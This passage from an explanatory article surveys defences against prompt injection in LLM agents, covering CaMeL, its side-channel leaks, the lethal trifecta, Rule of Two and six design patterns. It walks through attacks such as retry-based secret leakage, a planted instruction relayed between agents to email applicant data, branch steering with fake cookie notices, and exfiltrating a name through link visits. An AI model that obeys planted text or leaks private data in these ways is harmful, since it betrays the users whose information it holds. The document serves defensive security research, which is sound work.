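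*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that CaMeL treats the first prompt as fully trusted. CaMeL would have written its program from the attacker's prompt that the employee pasted into Claude Code, so it would not have protected the employee unless a policy also restricted who could receive cloud credentials.

### Leaks through side channels

Private data can also leave through a side channel, a route the designers did not intend to carry information. Garby and colleagues found one in the way CaMeL tags values. Suppose a program first records that a customer is rich, then corrects the record if the balance is low. If the customer is rich, the program leaves the record unchanged. CaMeL tags a value only when the program changes it, so the record stays marked as public and a later line could email it to anyone, even though it now reveals something about the balance.

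An attacker can't order the privileged model to write a program like this, so the flaw is hard to exploit on purpose. The second leak that Garby and colleagues describe is more systematic. If a program fails, CaMeL has the privileged model try again, and whether a policy blocked the last attempt can depend on secret data. One refusal reveals one yes-or-no answer, but twenty such answers are enough to identify one number among a million.

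*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, also from November 2026, considers an attacker who can see which requests the software has refused. It finds that showing the full request can reveal private notes, because the refused message may quote them, but showing only the name of the refused tool is harmless. CaMeL's guarantee depends on its interpreter, where engineers still need to repair faults like these.

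### Who writes the policies

CaMeL requires someone to decide which data may go where. For AgentDojo's four small simulated settings, it uses 28 policies for actions, as well as rules for tagging the output of 46 other functions. A real company has many more tools, and its staff and their permissions change every week.

Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge this burden and the danger that users will tire of confirming actions. In the passage Willison quotes, they say plainly that CaMeL does not solve prompt injection. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he still struggles to write such policies.

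A policy that asks the user instead of refusing also makes a deterministic control probabilistic, because the user may approve a dangerous action. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers approved about six out of seven dangerous commands. If CaMeL's users were as inattentive, they would let their documents go to most of the strangers' addresses that it flagged. Strict policies make this worse by asking for confirmation often.

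### Simpler rules

Some rules need no special interpreter. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can use the content to make the agent read the data and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, and Willison thinks external communication is generally the easiest to remove.

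This rule is only about theft. An agent with no outside connection can still delete the files it works on. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, from October 2025, therefore widens the last item to include changing anything. It allows an unsupervised agent at most two of three properties in a session: processing untrusted input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. Red Hat describes a very similar rule suggested by the engineer Tim Kellogg, which assigns a colour to each risk and allows each agent at most two colours.

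These rules are easy to explain and check, but they are blunt. An ordinary email assistant reads strangers' messages, sees private mail and sends replies, so both the trifecta and the Rule of Two would stop it from working unsupervised. CaMeL would let it do all three and restrict only which data can reach which action.

In June 2025 Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, some of whom had worked on CaMeL, set out six design patterns between these extremes. Willison (2025) summarises them in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

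| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The agent starts actions but never sees their results | Nothing the agent does |
| Plan, then execute | The agent fixes its list of actions before reading | The content of those actions, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a limited answer, such as yes or no | That answer |
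| Dual LLM | One model plans and another reads | Values used in planned actions, such as an address |
| Code, then execute (CaMeL) | The planning model writes a program and software tracks the data | Whatever the program and policies allow |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the agent writes its reply | The database query made from the prompt |

Some tasks don't require CaMeL. A shop that wants a chatbot to open the right help page can use the action selector and not worry about injections in its web pages. A company that wants an agent to sort hundreds of invoices can use map-reduce, and the worst an attacker can do is get an invoice into the wrong pile.

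### Versions for teams of agents and for screens

Many products now have one agent hand parts of a job to others, but CaMeL's guarantee does not automatically extend to such a team. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team in which a coordinator asked a database agent for information on job applicants, then told a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. Each agent ran CaMeL separately. The database agent and the coordinator both handled an instruction planted in the database as data, but the coordinator pasted it into its message to the notification agent. The notification agent treated that message as its user's request and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

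An extension called multi-CaMeL makes the coordinator send instructions and data separately, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that contains data from a tool. On a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL.

The researchers used no policies, so any loss of usefulness came from the fixed programs. On a set of industrial tasks, CaMeL reduced the share completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. The extension reduced it by another 3.2 points on average. Most failures happened because the agent needed a step it could not identify until it had seen some data. The smaller loss for the strongest models supports the hope that better planners will make such designs more practical, although 13 points is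 still a large loss.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect. A policy can judge "send this file to this address", but the effect of a click depends on what is under the pointer. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planning model write programs with branches for screens that might appear, such as a cookie notice. These programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four for AgentDojo. The whole system used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent.

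Foerster and colleagues report that their protected agent kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance. They measured this on 109 tasks that an unprotected agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed, and counted a task as solved if any of five attempts worked. The protected agent solved 28% of the tasks on the first attempt, which is closer to what a user would experience.

They also showed how an attacker can exploit the prepared branches, a method they call *branch steering*. Because the program includes a step for closing cookie notices, an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice can get the agent to click on it and open the attacker's website without departing from its program. They tried to defend against this with other models that checked the screen, but attackers got past those too.

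Garby and colleagues addressed the lost tasks differently. Their agent, Randori, lets the planning model declare in advance that it will accept a particular untrusted value, such as the payee named in a bill that the user wants paid. With GPT-5.2, Randori solved 75% of the bank tasks, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both by replacing a payment request that the user had told the agent to follow. They also gave a computer-checked proof that Randori's interpreter does not have the kind of tagging flaw they had found in CaMeL.

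Nikolaou and colleagues' system, CaMeLoT, checks the whole program before it runs, so it can enforce rules about order, such as requiring approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. It also avoids wasting work on a job that a policy would later block. But it doesn't make strict policies less strict. CaMeLoT blocked the same 17 of AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks as CaMeL.

### Fixed rules in products

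Companies have so far released simpler measures than CaMeL, mostly aimed at outside communication. As Willison recounts in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, OpenAI began rolling out Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT in June 2026. It limits network requests that could carry data to an attacker, using rules that don't rely on a model's judgement. Text planted by an attacker can still make ChatGPT's answers wrong. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said that the mode reduces functionality and is meant for people at higher risk. Willison welcomed it but concluded that ChatGPT's default settings don't give robust protection against a determined attacker trying to steal data.

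Anthropic applies a fixed rule to Claude's tool for opening web pages. The tool could open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from pages Claude had already opened. This kept an attacker from having Claude add private data to the end of an address and visit it. In July 2026 Ayush Paul described a website that had a link for each letter of the alphabet and told Claude to find the user's profile by spelling out their name. The site's owner could read the name from the sequence of visits, and Paul also obtained the user's home city and employer. Anthropic blocked this attack by removing the permission to open linked pages, so the tool can no longer follow links from page to page.

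Lists of approved addresses also go out of date. In 2025 researchers extracted customer records from Salesforce's agent through an approved address whose registration had lapsed. According to O'Reilly, they had bought the address for about five dollars.

### The case for open-ended agents

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that their patterns stop agents from performing arbitrary tasks. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. Critics can reply that people want agents because they can perform arbitrary tasks. A coding agent reads an error message and then decides what to try, and an assistant told to deal with today's post can't list its actions before opening the letters. A program written in advance will either fail when something unexpected happens or, like the one with a branch for every tool, allow for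 so many possibilities that it provides no protection.

The models' own resistance strengthens this objection. Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks on the version of AgentDojo for teams, so on that test CaMeL would have reduced the number of tasks it completed without stopping any more attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating this result as evidence of general robustness, because the attacks were fixed and stronger adaptive ones have beaten every leading model tested. Claude Code's auto mode also had a perfect score, and one of its developers joked that Anthropic should have titled its results "defeating the lethal trifecta". That score stood for less than three weeks before Rehberger published his attack.

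A more practical reply is to check each action as it comes up instead of fixing the whole program in advance. The O'Reilly article describes an agent that approves invoices. Ordinary code rejects any invoice above $50,000 or from an unregistered supplier, and refers any other invoice above $10,000 to a person. The agent can read anything and change its plans, but the code would block a planted instruction to pay $1.2 million. An instruction to make a mistaken $9,000 payment to a registered supplier would still succeed, so the company also needs a limit on the number or total value of payments.

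David C relays a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model is processing text from someone, it should have only that person's privileges. This would suit an email assistant, which could draft a reply to a stranger's message but not open the user's other files while doing so. The rule keeps much of the convenience, but the user has to step in whenever a stranger's reasonable request needs private information.

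The tasks themselves also account for some of the lost usefulness. Garby and colleagues cite a similar system, TypeGuard, that solved 15 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks without policies and eight with them. Its developers observed that many of the tasks involve movements of data "that no secure policy would admit". Paying whatever a letter demands is risky for a human assistant too, so a benchmark that counts every refusal as a failure makes the safe design look worse than it is.

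Coding remains the hardest case because so much of the work is reading other people's text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a quarantined model could turn outside documentation into a strictly formatted list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters, so the coding agent never sees the original. The agent would lose the explanations and examples that programmers rely on. Willison wondered whether even 30 characters were too many, since an attacker could name a function `run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance`, after the command that deletes everything in a folder.
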